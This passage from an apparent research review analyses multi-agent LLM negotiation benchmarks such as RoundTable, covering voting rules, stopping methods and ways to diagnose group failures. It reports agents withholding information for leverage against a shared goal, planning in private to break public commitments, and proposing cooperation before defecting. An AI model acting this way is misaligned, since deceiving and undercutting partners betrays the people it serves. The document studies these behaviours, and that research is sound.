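A low total could mean that agents withheld information, or that they failed to ask for it or use it. To separate these explanations, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent out all the necessary requests, and the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. In the other, it answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. They also tried three remedies with the original rules: spelling out the best policy in the prompt, paying the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece it shared, and hiding the public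 information about how the others were doing. The table shows the results as percentages of what the perfect program achieved (the last three columns converted from task counts):

| Model | Original rules | Requests automated | Answers automated | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sharing | Others' results hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
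| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

The evidence that o3 was unwilling to share is good. Its agents did the task almost perfectly when the system supplied the answers, but very badly when they had to answer one another to succeed. In 39 percent of their private notes, they wrote about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting their own tasks first. One called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip", although it could have given away a copy without losing anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. The bonus, which gave a selfish agent a reason to share, nearly tripled o3's output.

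The case against o3-mini is weaker, although Yadav and colleagues put it in the same category. Its agents answered 95 percent of requests under the original rules. If automation only replaced the asking, the group's output should have stayed the same or risen, but it fell from 50 to 17 percent. The share of requests the agents answered fell to 77 percent, and the share of tasks they submitted when they had the pieces fell from 95 to 61 percent. Almost none of their private notes mentioned withholding or leverage, even though the notes came from runs with very low output. The volume of automatic requests seems to have overwhelmed them. Automating one side of the exchange is a good way to diagnose a group, but it also changes the workload of the agents on the other side.

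The changes that helped each model don't always match the problem it seemed to have, either. GPT-5-mini looks unwilling to cooperate in the automated tests, yet spelling out the policy helped it more than paying it did. The policy includes an instruction to send information to agents who request it, so it may have changed the model's interpretation of what cooperation required as well as how to do it. Hiding others' results helped o3-mini the most but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average. In that condition the researchers also removed the agents' memory of their own earlier notes, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

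The setup may have encouraged the bargaining by showing each agent, every turn, a board of all ten agents' revenues with its own marked. The agents therefore had a cooperative goal but an individual scoreboard. RoundTable also gives agents mixed signals, in its case an individual goal and cooperative language, and in both setups models differ in which signal they follow.

Stating the group's goal therefore doesn't ensure that agents pursue it, even when they lose nothing by doing so. It comes close for some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 99 percent with automated requests. Newer models may follow such instructions better. The conflict in RoundTable is also sharper, because agents lose the goods they give up, whereas agents in the information game keep the information they send. To raise the total, a RoundTable agent may have to accept less than it could have won.

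### Changing only the objective

The cleanest test would run the same Cobb-Douglas economy twice, once with the RoundTable prompt and once with that prompt plus a sentence about the group's total. A search in December 2026 found no published experiment of this kind. Huynh and colleagues used a similar method when they changed a single sentence, but that sentence was about the agent's own payoff.

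The nearest match in substance is an older paper, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), in which two agents divided five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, and neither scored any points if they failed to agree. In one version each agent's score was the value of its own items, and in the other it was the sum of both agents' values. The best possible average was 15 points for the pair in both versions.

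GPT-4 agents averaged 4.3 points each when they played for themselves, or about 8.6 for the pair. When they played for their combined score, the pair averaged 8.8. The change of objective raised the result only from roughly 57 to 59 percent of the maximum. Liao and colleagues describe this as a small-scale test, and GPT-4 was not good at the game, so its pairs may have fallen short for reasons unrelated to their objective.

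They then trained the weaker GPT-3.5 separately on each version, repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own above-average games. The best cooperative pairs reached a total of 12.1 points, again only slightly more than the 11.6 reached by the best selfish pairs. But after ten rounds of training, 90 percent of the cooperative games ended in a Pareto-efficient division, compared with 46 percent of the selfish ones. An objective can apparently change how agents divide things without changing their total score much.

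This experiment revealed the group objective in RoundTable by replacing each agent's own goal with it. This tests whether the agents can find and agree on the best total when they have no reason to compete. The experimenter could instead leave each agent with its own goal and mention that the group's total will be scored. A perfectly selfish agent would ignore that information, so any effect would measure how much weight the model gives to the group's result, or to pleasing the experimenter.

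Liao and colleagues also give a formula for objectives in between, in which an agent's score is its own points plus some fraction of the other's. Even a modest fraction could make a large difference in the Cobb-Douglas economy. A purely selfish RoundTable agent would most like to own everything, which yields 63 percent of the highest total. If it counted each point of the others' utility as half a point of its own, it would most like the allocation calculated earlier for the case where its utility counts double, which yields 94 percent.

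Agents can also do less with a group objective if they don't know each other's preferences. An agent that is supposed to maximise total utility can't calculate the total for any proposal if it knows only its own utility function. It first has to ask the others about theirs, though they have no reason to lie if they share its goal. An experiment that reveals the objective but hides preferences could therefore find no effect simply because the agents didn't know how to help.

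It is better to vary both the disclosure and the objective. Three levels of disclosure and three versions of the objective (own utility only, own utility with a note that the total is scored, and total utility as the goal) make nine conditions. Under majority voting, the final scores of the gpt-4o-mini groups in RoundTable had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across runs. If a new model's scores vary as much, 30 runs per condition would be enough to reliably detect only differences of more than about 4.5 points between two conditions, and 100 runs would lower that threshold to about 2.5 points. Neither number of runs would be enough to detect an effect as small as the one in GPT-4's item-division games.

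## Running and stopping the rounds of talk, proposals and votes

The agents have ten rounds to agree on an allocation, whatever they know at the start. The voting rule affects whether they agree, how soon they do, and how evenly they share the goods. It has surprisingly little effect on total utility in the groups that agree.

### One round, step by step

The agents write their messages at the same time, so they can't reply to each other within a round. An agent that asks a question in round one gets its answer in round two, after the group has voted once. If an agent names its favourite good in its first message, the others don't have to use a round to ask.

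Each agent reasons in private before it proposes an allocation. The agents also submit their proposals simultaneously, so three agents that agree in principle can still propose three slightly different divisions. The software should then check that no proposal allocates more than 100 units of any good.

The agents vote on everyone's latest proposal and the standing allocation (the one last approved), so once an allocation has passed, a group of three chooses among up to four options. The group can vote to keep the standing allocation, but a proposal with enough votes replaces it.

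If each agent needs one model call per phase, a ten-round run with three agents takes 90 calls. Comparing six voting rules over 100 runs each takes 54,000 calls, so there is good reason to check whether all ten rounds are useful.

### Six ways to count votes

*RoundTable* compares six voting rules. In their usual forms they work like this:

| Rule | What each agent submits | What wins |
|---|---|---|
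| Unanimous | Yes or no to each option | An option that every agent approves |
| Majority | Yes or no to each option | An option that more than half the agents approve |
| Plurality | Its favourite option | The option with the most votes |
| Rated | A score for each option | The option with the highest total score |
| Ranked | All the options in order of preference | The option with the best overall placing |
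| Cumulative | A fixed number of points, divided among the options as it likes | The option with the most points |

Voting rules vary between studies. The Borda count is a common way to count rankings. With four options, it gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last. For cumulative voting, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) gives each agent up to 25 points to distribute among the options.

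Under the unanimous and majority rules, a vote can fail because no option has enough support. The other four rules produce a winner in every round, barring ties.

A made-up ballot shows how much the rules' results can differ. Four agents are dividing 100 units of each of four goods, and the current allocation is an even split. The table gives each agent's utility under the even split and under three feasible proposals.

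| Option | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Plan A | 45 | 45 | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| Plan B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 140 |
| Plan C | 20 | 20 | 35 | 70 | 145 |

Suppose each agent approves any plan that gives it more than the even split, scores each option by its own utility, and puts all its cumulative points on its favourite.

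- **Unanimous:** the even split stays, because at least one agent objects to every plan.
- **Majority:** plan B wins. It has three approvals out of four, and the other plans have two each.
- **Plurality:** plan A wins with the votes of agents 1 and 2. Plans B and C get one vote each.
- **Rated:** plan C wins with a total score of 145.
- **Ranked:** plan B wins with 8 Borda points, against 6 for plan A and 5 each for plan C and the even split.
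- **Cumulative:** plan A wins with half of all the points.

Rated voting finds the highest total here only because the agents score honestly and on the same scale. A selfish agent has an incentive to exaggerate. If each agent gave its favourite 100 and everything else 0, plan A would win. Rankings limit exaggeration because a second place earns 2 points however narrowly the agent prefers its first choice, but an agent can still rank a strong rival plan last.

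### A hundred runs under each rule

Cho and colleagues ran each rule 100 times with three gpt-4o-mini agents. After ten rounds, groups under the unanimity rule were at 48.5 percent of the optimum, while groups under each of the other five rules were at 77 to 80 percent.

That three-point range is too narrow to rank the five rules. The standard deviation is about 9 points, so an average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.9. Even if the five rules were equally good, the best and worst averages would typically differ by about two points.

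The voting rules differ much more clearly in the early rounds. The cumulative score averages the group's share of the optimum over the rounds so far. After three rounds, it was 77.3 percent under ranked voting, 64.1 percent under majority voting and 21.8 percent under unanimous voting. Most of this difference probably comes from rounds in which the group had not yet approved an allocation and therefore scored zero. If an approved allocation scored about 79 percent of the optimum no matter when it was approved, majority groups spent an average of a little over half a round without one, and unanimous groups had one in force for only about 28 percent of the first three rounds.

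In the ranked result, groups that averaged 77.3 percent over the first three rounds ended no higher than 80, so further talk in the remaining seven rounds added less than three points.

### Why unanimity scored so low

Only 62 percent of the unanimous runs ever agreed on an allocation. The others count as zeros in the average of 48.5 percent, so the runs that agreed must have averaged:

$$\frac{48.5}{0.62}\approx78.2\ \text{percent}$$

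This is about the same as under the other rules, so nearly all of unanimity's deficit comes from failure to agree. Every run used the same economy and instructions and differed only in how the conversation happened to go, so the 62 percent were not easier cases.

A stalled run is a poor result even for a selfish agent, which gets zero utility instead of the 33.3 it would get from an even split. By the tenth round, it should therefore accept almost any proposal. These agents coordinated no better than chance. If three agents each cast one random vote among three proposals, they would all pick the same one in a ninth of rounds, and at least once in 69 percent of ten-round runs.

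Agents can fail to agree even when they have no conflicting interests. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a single number between 0 and 50. Each agent began with a random number and had no preference about which number the group chose. A run succeeded if two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the agents then held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

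Of 600 runs, 41.6 percent succeeded, and most of the failed groups ran out of time. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. Qwen3-14B's success rate was 75.4 percent when the prompt didn't mention that some agents might be malicious and 59.1 percent when it did, though none were malicious. These are small open-weight models from 2025, and leading models would probably do better. But the experiment makes it more plausible that many of the stalled RoundTable groups failed to coordinate and were not simply holding out for better terms.

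Unanimity's main advantage is fairness. The lowest utility in a group averaged 88 percent of the highest, compared with 58 to 67 percent under the other rules. This average must either count the stalled runs as perfectly fair or leave them out. The runs that reached agreement averaged about 81 percent in the first case and 88 percent in the second. Both figures are well above those for the other rules, as would be expected when any agent can block a deal that gives it much less than the others.

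The agents traded in the right direction but stopped much too early, so the agreed deals were still far from the optimum. Nearly equal utilities and a total of 78 percent would result if each agent took about 46 units of its favourite good and 27 of each of the others.

### Is majority voting inefficient?

*RoundTable* criticises majority voting, a common default in groups of AI agents, as inefficient because a proposal needs so much support to pass. The early scores support this criticism, with majority groups 13 points behind ranked groups over the first three rounds, but the difference had almost disappeared by round ten.

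So the criticism applies to majority voting's speed but not to its final result. A group that must act after two or three rounds should avoid majority voting, but one that can take ten rounds loses almost nothing by using it, because the agents receive only the final allocation. The extra support that majority voting requires doesn't seem to make shares more equal, since its fairness of 64 percent is in the middle of the range for the five rules.

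This could change in larger groups. The poor results for four agents, who needed three votes, suggest that a high voting threshold can also lower the final total.

### What a veto protects

Majority and unanimous voting differ more when an agent has something to lose. Ali compared them in 12 games in which three GPT-4.1 representatives with conflicting interests chose from a menu of eight plans. Only one plan was a compromise that benefited all three groups. If a vote failed, every group received a known fallback payoff. Each game had two versions, giving 24 final votes under each rule.

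Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each of those 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. Requiring three yes votes on the same majority ballots would have blocked all 15 harmful deals. The veto was therefore effective at blocking harmful deals, but the agents rarely proposed alternatives. Under unanimity, the representative who controlled the final offer put the compromise to a vote in only two of 24 cases.

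Prompting the proposer to count supporters may lead it to offer the compromise more often. Ali took the conversations from the 12 unanimous games and asked the model for new final offers. With the standard instructions, it proposed the compromise once. When Ali showed it how many groups each plan would benefit and told it to assume that groups vote for gains and against losses, it proposed the compromise nine times. Nobody voted on the new offers, so the result applies only to proposals.

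Blocking a deal that harms one group can also lower the total. In one of Ali's later games, which used Qwen3-Next-80B and required unanimity, a failed vote was worth 41 points to the first group and 42 to each of the others. The second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, the second representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback. The totals are 125 for the fallback, 169 for the requested plan and 181 for the rejected offer. Under majority rule, the same votes would have passed the offer, producing the highest total on the menu but leaving the second group nine points below its fallback. An experimenter who looks only at total utility would count that as a success.

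In RoundTable, the fallback is zero until the group approves an allocation, so an agent has no reason to keep vetoing proposals until the talks end. An approved allocation becomes the new fallback, and because changing it requires unanimity, each agent can veto a change that would reduce its share.

### Messages get longer and say less

In the exchange economy, the average message grew from about 43 words to about 91 over a run, while the amount of new content fell. By the later rounds, the agents were mostly repeating what they had already told each other. This fits the scores, which hardly improved in that period.

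Cutting every run to the same smaller number of rounds would stop some groups before they agree and let others go on repeating themselves. Cho and colleagues therefore tested five methods for deciding when to stop each group. They compared these with an "oracle", a benchmark that picks the best-scoring round after the run has finished.

One of the five stopping methods, consecutive agreement, ends the discussion once the group has agreed for several rounds in a row. It almost never triggered in the exchange economy, which is unsurprising because each agent can nearly always think of an allocation it prefers to the current one. Agents that share a goal, like those predicting film ratings in RoundTable's other task, have less reason to reopen a decision.

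Another method uses the text of the messages instead of the votes. It measures the information distance between rounds, which shrinks as messages become repetitive, and stops the talks when they add little that is new. It ended runs after 3.3 rounds on average, which cut the number of model calls by about two thirds. It also raised the result by 1 to 4 points under five of the voting rules, compared with letting the agents continue to round ten. The gain is small, but needing fewer model calls would be useful even if the scores had stayed the same.

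Under unanimity, stopping runs when agents repeated themselves lowered the score from 48 to 39 percent. If agreed allocations were again worth about 78 percent of the optimum, only half of the stopped runs reached agreement, compared with 62 percent of the full-length ones, so about 12 more runs in 100 would have agreed if allowed to continue. Agents who repeat themselves after reaching a deal have probably finished, but without a deal they may still be slowly resolving a disagreement.

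The obvious fix is to end the talks for repetition only after the group has approved an allocation. This would change little under the five less demanding rules, because groups using them usually approve an allocation early.

### What "13 percent closer to oracle" means

The abstract of *RoundTable* reports that language-based stopping methods bring performance 13 percent closer to the oracle. This figure pools the exchange economy (12 percent) and the film-rating task (15 percent). It is the share of the gap to the oracle that the methods closed, not a 13 percent improvement in performance. If a group finished at 78 percent of the optimum and its best round reached 88 percent, closing 13 percent of that gap would bring it to 79.3 percent.

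The average also obscures a difference between the rules. The same method improved results under five of them but made results much worse under the sixth, unanimous voting. An experimenter who uses unanimous voting and relies on the average would choose a method that makes the results worse.

The oracle is a very demanding standard. It picks the best of ten rounds, so it benefits from luck as well as good timing. If a group's total varied randomly and independently from round to round, with a mean of 78 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points, its best round would average about 86 percent. No method that decides in advance could gain those roughly 8 points. The oracle also requires information about everyone's utility, which nobody has outside an experiment.

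### Newer ways to stop

Several 2026 studies use more refined stopping rules, though on tasks without opposing interests. The text-based method in Shrivastava (2026), *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, is the most similar to RoundTable's. One agent writes drafts and another criticises them, and the loop ends when successive drafts stop changing in meaning and their measured quality stops improving. The quality condition helps avoid stopping a group that is stuck on a poor result, but in a negotiation it would need someone outside the group to judge the allocation.

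Shrivastava's way of comparing stopping methods carries over more easily. Shrivastava generates the full sequence of drafts once, then replays each stopping method on it. For RoundTable, an experimenter could let every group finish its ten rounds and work out afterwards where each method would have stopped. Every method would then be tested on the same conversations, so differences between methods could not come from chance differences between groups.

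Replay is valid only if the agents don't know what ends the talks. If they did, an agent happy with the current allocation could repeat itself to end the run before the others found something better.

Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, stop a debate when the agents' answers are concentrated enough. If $p_i$ is the share of agents who currently choose answer $i$, the spread of their answers is:

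$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

This is zero when everyone agrees and largest when every answer has equal support. The debate ends when $H$ falls below a threshold that depends on the number of agents $n$:

$$\theta=H_{\max}\left(1-e^{-0.14\,n}\right)$$

With four possible answers, $H_{\max}$ is 2. For three agents the threshold is 0.69, and a two-to-one split has an $H$ of 0.92, so a RoundTable group of three would have to wait for unanimity, which the experimenter wants to avoid. For seven agents the threshold is 1.25, so a four-to-three split ends the debate ($H=0.99$) and a three-two-two split doesn't ($H=1.56$). The method is more promising for larger groups, but the software would still need to treat nearly identical allocations as the same answer.

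When a group must be unanimous, it helps to distinguish deadlock from lack of time. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), twelve simulated jurors deliberate for up to 150 turns, and a jury counts as hung if nobody changes their vote in three consecutive rounds of voting, which takes 36 turns. Juries of GPT-4o agents typically stopped after 44 to 64 turns. In RoundTable, the same test would separate runs in which agents were still changing their positions at round ten from runs in which they had stopped. Only the former would be likely to benefit from more rounds. Ten rounds may be too short for a three-round test, though, since the agents spend the first few finding out what the others want.

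*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses a statistical test to decide when to end a debate. After each round, a judge model scores how close the agents are to consensus, and the debate ends once the scores so far give strong enough evidence for or against consensus. The experimenter chooses in advance how often the test may be wrong in each direction, and needs a small set of earlier debates to calibrate it. A test like this could end a hopeless negotiation early, but if the rule is unanimity and the test wrongly judges a negotiation hopeless, the group loses everything it would have gained by agreeing.

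### Voting on questions that have right answers

Most research on how language-model agents should make group decisions uses questions with a known answer. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven decision methods, keeping everything else the same. Voting methods improved performance by 13.2 percent on reasoning tasks and consensus methods by 2.8 percent on knowledge tasks, each compared with the other methods. Performance improved with more agents but worsened with more rounds of discussion before the vote.

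The comparison between voting and consensus doesn't carry over to RoundTable, because agents in an exchange economy vote to settle a conflict of interests. No agreement is more correct than another, and the agents that lose the vote get fewer goods. When every agent wants the right answer, a vote pools their guesses, and an outvoted agent loses nothing if the others were right.

For the same reason, the conclusion of *Debate or Vote* that majority voting alone accounts for most of the gains usually credited to debate may not apply to RoundTable. The study covers seven benchmarks and models debate as a process in which a round doesn't change an agent's belief in the right answer on average. That is plausible when all the agents have read the same question. But RoundTable agents can't know each other's tastes at the start, so their first messages give the others new information. If they voted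 without talking, they could propose little except an even split or a larger share for themselves.

The finding about extra rounds fits RoundTable better, since its agents also gained little after the third round. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, found the same pattern on legal questions, where Qwen3-8B agents became less accurate as their discussions got longer. They also compared consensus with ranked voting in groups of three. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three years of Japanese test questions:

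| Model | Consensus | Ranked voting | One agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.5 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.6 | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2 | 89.4 | 81.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 64.5 | 68.5 | 71.9 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for models with at least 30 billion parameters and voting works better for smaller ones, because small models too readily adopt a wrong answer that is stated confidently. They tested two models in each size group, so this evidence is only suggestive. For two of the four models, a single agent did better than either kind of group. Bilgin and colleagues found that the best method also depends on the task. With five agents, unanimous consensus did best on four-option questions for some models, while early majority voting did best overall on yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning.

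The consensus method in *L-MAD* asks for unanimity at first but accepts a two-thirds majority when time runs out, so a single holdout can't block a decision. RoundTable's unanimous rule has no such fallback. If the 38 percent of RoundTable runs that stalled under that rule had instead ended with a majority decision worth about 79 percent of the optimum, the rule's average would have risen from 48.5 to about 78 percent.

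That estimate assumes the agents would behave the same way, and selfish agents might not. Two agents who expect a majority vote in the last round could refuse every fair offer until then and shut out the third. A safer fallback is an even split in round ten if nothing has passed. Its total is only 63 percent of the optimum, but it would have raised the average to about 72.5. An agent could gain by waiting for the even split only if the current offers gave it less than an equal share.

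### Choosing a rule

Ranked voting has the best evidence for reaching a high total in few rounds. It nearly always gives the group something in the first round, and it leaves agents less room to exaggerate than scores or points do. Ranked voting with stopping on repetition should need about a third as many model calls as a full run.

If all ten rounds take place anyway, total utility gives no reason to prefer any one of the five rules that don't require unanimity. Majority voting is then a sensible default for testing a new model, because the results can be compared with most of the published scores for other models and group sizes, which also use it.

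Requiring unanimity is the right choice when every agent represents someone who must not lose out, as long as the design includes a fallback and doesn't cut the talks short before a deal.

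## Finding out why a group fell short

A group that ends at 80 percent of the optimum may have miscalculated, failed to learn what its members want, or turned down a better deal that was already on the table. The score alone doesn't separate these explanations. Four questions help to do so, and it is best to ask them in this order:

1. Can one agent with all the information solve the problem?
2. Do groups do better when they can talk?
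3. Do they do better when the prompt reveals everyone's preferences?
4. What do the transcripts show?

If a single agent that sees everything can't find a good allocation, a group's failure to find one is weak evidence about how the group negotiates. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins worked through all four questions using a game that resembles RoundTable in some ways.

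### A game with private projects

Two agents draw on a common supply of three resources, for example 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each agent has its own budget and three private projects. An agent might earn 9 points each time it completes a project that needs one unit of wood and three of stone. The agents send up to five messages each and then submit their purchases at the same time. If together they request more of any resource than is available, the software cancels the round and both score zero. A game has four rounds, and each agent is told to maximise its own reward.

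To measure how far the agents' interests conflict, the researchers divided the highest possible joint reward by the sum of what each agent could earn if it had all the resources. A ratio of 1 means both agents can have their best outcome at once, while a ratio of 0.5 means they can together earn at most half that sum.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played in every pairing, including against copies of themselves, for 720 games and 2,880 rounds. Efficiency is the pair's joint reward divided by the highest possible joint reward, so it corresponds to the share of the optimum in RoundTable.

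### One agent with all the information

Yao and colleagues first gave each of the three models complete scenarios to solve alone, and kept only the scenarios that all three solved in a single attempt. The pairs' failures are therefore unlikely to come from problems that were too hard. But a model that solves a scenario only half the time could still pass by luck, so several attempts per scenario would make a better filter.

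A theoretical argument supports treating the lone agent's result as a ceiling on the group's. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) points out that messages between agents can't contain more about the right answer than the information they were based on. An agent that sees all of that information and uses it perfectly therefore does at least as well as one that sees only the messages.

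Real models don't use information perfectly. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) sent Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form and had it look up one entry. It got 22 of 25 cases right, and all 25 when it had more room to reason. A lone agent that fails this first test may only need a larger reasoning allowance.

For RoundTable, the experimenter can show one copy of the model all three utility functions and ask for the allocation with the highest total. The experimenter can also ask for an allocation that every agent prefers to the even split, since self-interested agents need to find one and haven't been told to maximise the total. In a third test, the experimenter gives the model only its own function and asks which of two bundles is better, such as 100 units of its favourite good and nothing else, or a third of everything. A model that often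 gets this wrong can't vote sensibly, even if it negotiates well.

### With and without talk

To measure the value of talk, Yao and colleagues had copies of each model play without any messages:

| Ratio (lower means more conflict) | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk | Rounds not cancelled, without talk | Rounds not cancelled, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
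| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

The silent condition had relatively few games, but the differences are far too large to be noise.

Most of the benefit came from avoiding cancelled rounds. At the highest level of conflict, dividing efficiency by the share of rounds that survived gives about 83 percent for silent pairs and 91 percent for talking pairs. So when silent agents avoided a collision, they did nearly as well as agents who had talked. (The surviving silent rounds may have been easier ones, which would make this comparison too kind to them.)

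RoundTable agents can't collide in this way because they vote on complete allocations, so talk may matter less there. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents reached agreement 96.4 percent of the time when they could exchange only numerical offers, compared with 98.9 percent when they could also write messages. The flagship models captured 98.3 percent of the possible gains without messages. Offers also reveal an agent's preferences, as when it keeps asking for more of one good.

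A silent version of RoundTable would remove the messages but keep the proposals and votes. If it scored as well as the normal version, the messages would not be improving the score, but the agents might still be learning from each other's proposals.

### Revealing the preferences

Yao and colleagues then ran 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini in which each agent's prompt included both agents' projects. Efficiency rose from 79.6 to 85.3 percent, and the share of cancelled rounds fell from 12.3 to 8.1 percent. But the share of rounds in which the pairs reached the joint optimum did not rise. It was 52.9 percent before the change and 50.0 percent after. Missing information therefore explains only part of the loss.

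This result comes from only one pair of models. Yao and colleagues say they chose it as the weakest mixed pair under strong conflict, with an efficiency of 74.0 percent, but their own results show that Qwen and Sonnet scored lower, at 63.8 percent. A weaker pair might have gained more.

In a further 12 games, the researchers also revealed each agent's reward function, and 64.6 percent of the 48 rounds reached the optimum. The sample is small, so the experiment needs repeating. The result is relevant to RoundTable because revealing a Cobb-Douglas function shows both what an agent wants and how much it values each bundle.

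If revealing preferences helps a RoundTable group, the next step is to find where communication failed. Chu and Shen distinguish messages that contain too little information, relevant facts that an agent never sends, and facts that the recipient receives but misuses. In one of their tasks, one agent knew the specifications a customer had ordered and another knew those of the product. When the agents reported only how likely they thought a match was, the combined prediction was right in 44 of 60 cases. When the software forwarded the specifications themselves, the final model was right in all 60. The message "Good 1 is my favourite" is similarly incomplete because it omits how much of the other goods the agent would give up for it.

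### What went wrong in the talks

**Equal splits.** In 12.5 percent of rounds, both agents asked for the same quantity of a shared resource, and 48.8 percent of those rounds were suboptimal. In one case, an agent explained that 6 units of stone would let it complete a project twice, for 18 points. Its partner suggested 5 each as a compromise, and the agent accepted, although 5 units would let it complete the project only once.

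However, an equal split isn't always a mistake. About 48 percent of all rounds missed the optimum, or 32 percent excluding cancelled rounds, so rounds with equal splits were at most moderately worse than the rest. Revealing the projects cut harmful equal splits from 5.0 to 1.7 percent of rounds, which suggests that agents fell back on them when they didn't know what their partner needed. In RoundTable, by contrast, an equal split is never the best allocation.

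When the projects stayed the same from round to round, agents sometimes anchored on a suboptimal allocation. They almost never repeated an allocation that had led to a cancelled round, but they repeated the allocation after 29.2 percent of the 339 rounds that were suboptimal but not cancelled. This rate was 40.7 percent when both agents remembered the earlier rounds and 15.9 percent when one agent's memory was reset between rounds.

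With all projects revealed, anchoring rose from 23.1 to 46.7 percent. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents settle on an early plan and then don't renegotiate. The plans were also better, which may partly explain the increase. If efficiency is an average over rounds, the rounds that were neither optimal nor cancelled averaged about 84 percent efficiency with the projects revealed and 77 percent without. Agents therefore had less to gain from reopening a deal, and doing so still risked a collision that would leave both with nothing.

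In 12.9 percent of rounds, an agent told its partner what to take, usually in its first message, before either had learned much. In the first round of games with fixed projects, partners followed 20.4 percent of these proposals exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 deferred most often and GPT-5 mini least often.

When the projects changed every round, this shortcut led to suboptimal outcomes more often than not. Yao and colleagues state this as a general result, but when the projects were fixed, the proposals that partners followed led to the optimum slightly more often than not. Accepting the first suggestion is risky mainly when the proposer lacked the information to judge it.

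Agents sometimes agreed on a division and then bought something else. Yao and colleagues had other language models label the transcripts, and 41.7 percent of cancelled rounds were labelled as having a broken commitment, compared with 7.4 percent of optimal ones. Revealing the projects only lowered the overall rate from 14.8 to 13.8 percent.

In one printed transcript, an agent proposed taking 2 units of stone and 8 of wood, and its partner agreed to take the rest. When buying, the agent recalculated its best bundle and asked for all 10 units of wood. This brought their combined request for wood to 12 units, more than the supply, so both scored zero. The researchers call this "proposer amnesia" and say that the agent's private reasoning doesn't mention the agreement. But in the printed reasoning, the agent assumes that its partner took 5 to 8 units of stone "as discussed". It remembered the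 part of the conversation that was useful to it, so "amnesia" seems to overstate what it forgot.

In another transcript, an agent offered to take 6 of the 10 units of stone. After its partner committed to buying the other 4, the agent announced that it would take all 10 because this would earn it 27 points. It then told the partner to focus on wood and "the remaining stone", although its plan left no stone for the partner.

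### Separating broken promises from mistakes

These transcripts show why it helps to record what an agent intends before it speaks. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games in which each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. When agents broke their word, they had usually planned to, and in the settings with the most deception they had planned to more than 90 percent of the time. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another, so an experimenter shouldn't assume that a model will be as honest in a new game as it was in a previous one.

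RoundTable has agents write private reasoning before proposals and votes but not before messages. Adding a short private plan before each message would show whether an agent that promised its vote meant to keep the promise.

An agent can also break a promise because it misunderstands the options. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes one exchange in which Claude called mutual defection "cooperation", and another in which it proposed cooperating and then defected while its opponent cooperated. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common either problem is.

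### Checking what the agents believed

A transcript can read well even when the agents have misunderstood each other. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, ran 160 two-agent negotiations over five issues. The agents agreed 96.2 percent of the time, but their deals lost 20.5 percent of the available joint value, compared with 24.1 percent for a randomly chosen deal that both sides would accept. On one issue both sides wanted the same outcome, but 76.6 percent of the deals missed it.

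The researchers then froze each transcript and asked a model, in the position of one negotiator, what the other side cared about most. It was right 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They showed the same transcripts to a reader with interests of its own, which was right 66.6 percent of the time when its interests matched the judged negotiator's and 51.6 percent when they were reversed. Since the transcripts were identical, the reader must have been projecting its own priorities onto the negotiator. In RoundTable, as noted earlier, this habit would lead agents to the even split.

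After a RoundTable run, an experimenter can show a copy of each agent the transcript and ask it what the other agents' favourites are, without influencing the run. Wrong answers suggest that communication failed, but right answers don't rule out other problems. In *Mind or Message?*, the half of the pairs with more accurate beliefs lost 20.0 percent of the joint value, compared with 21.3 percent for the other half. All the answers came from one model, so the accuracy figures may not hold for others.

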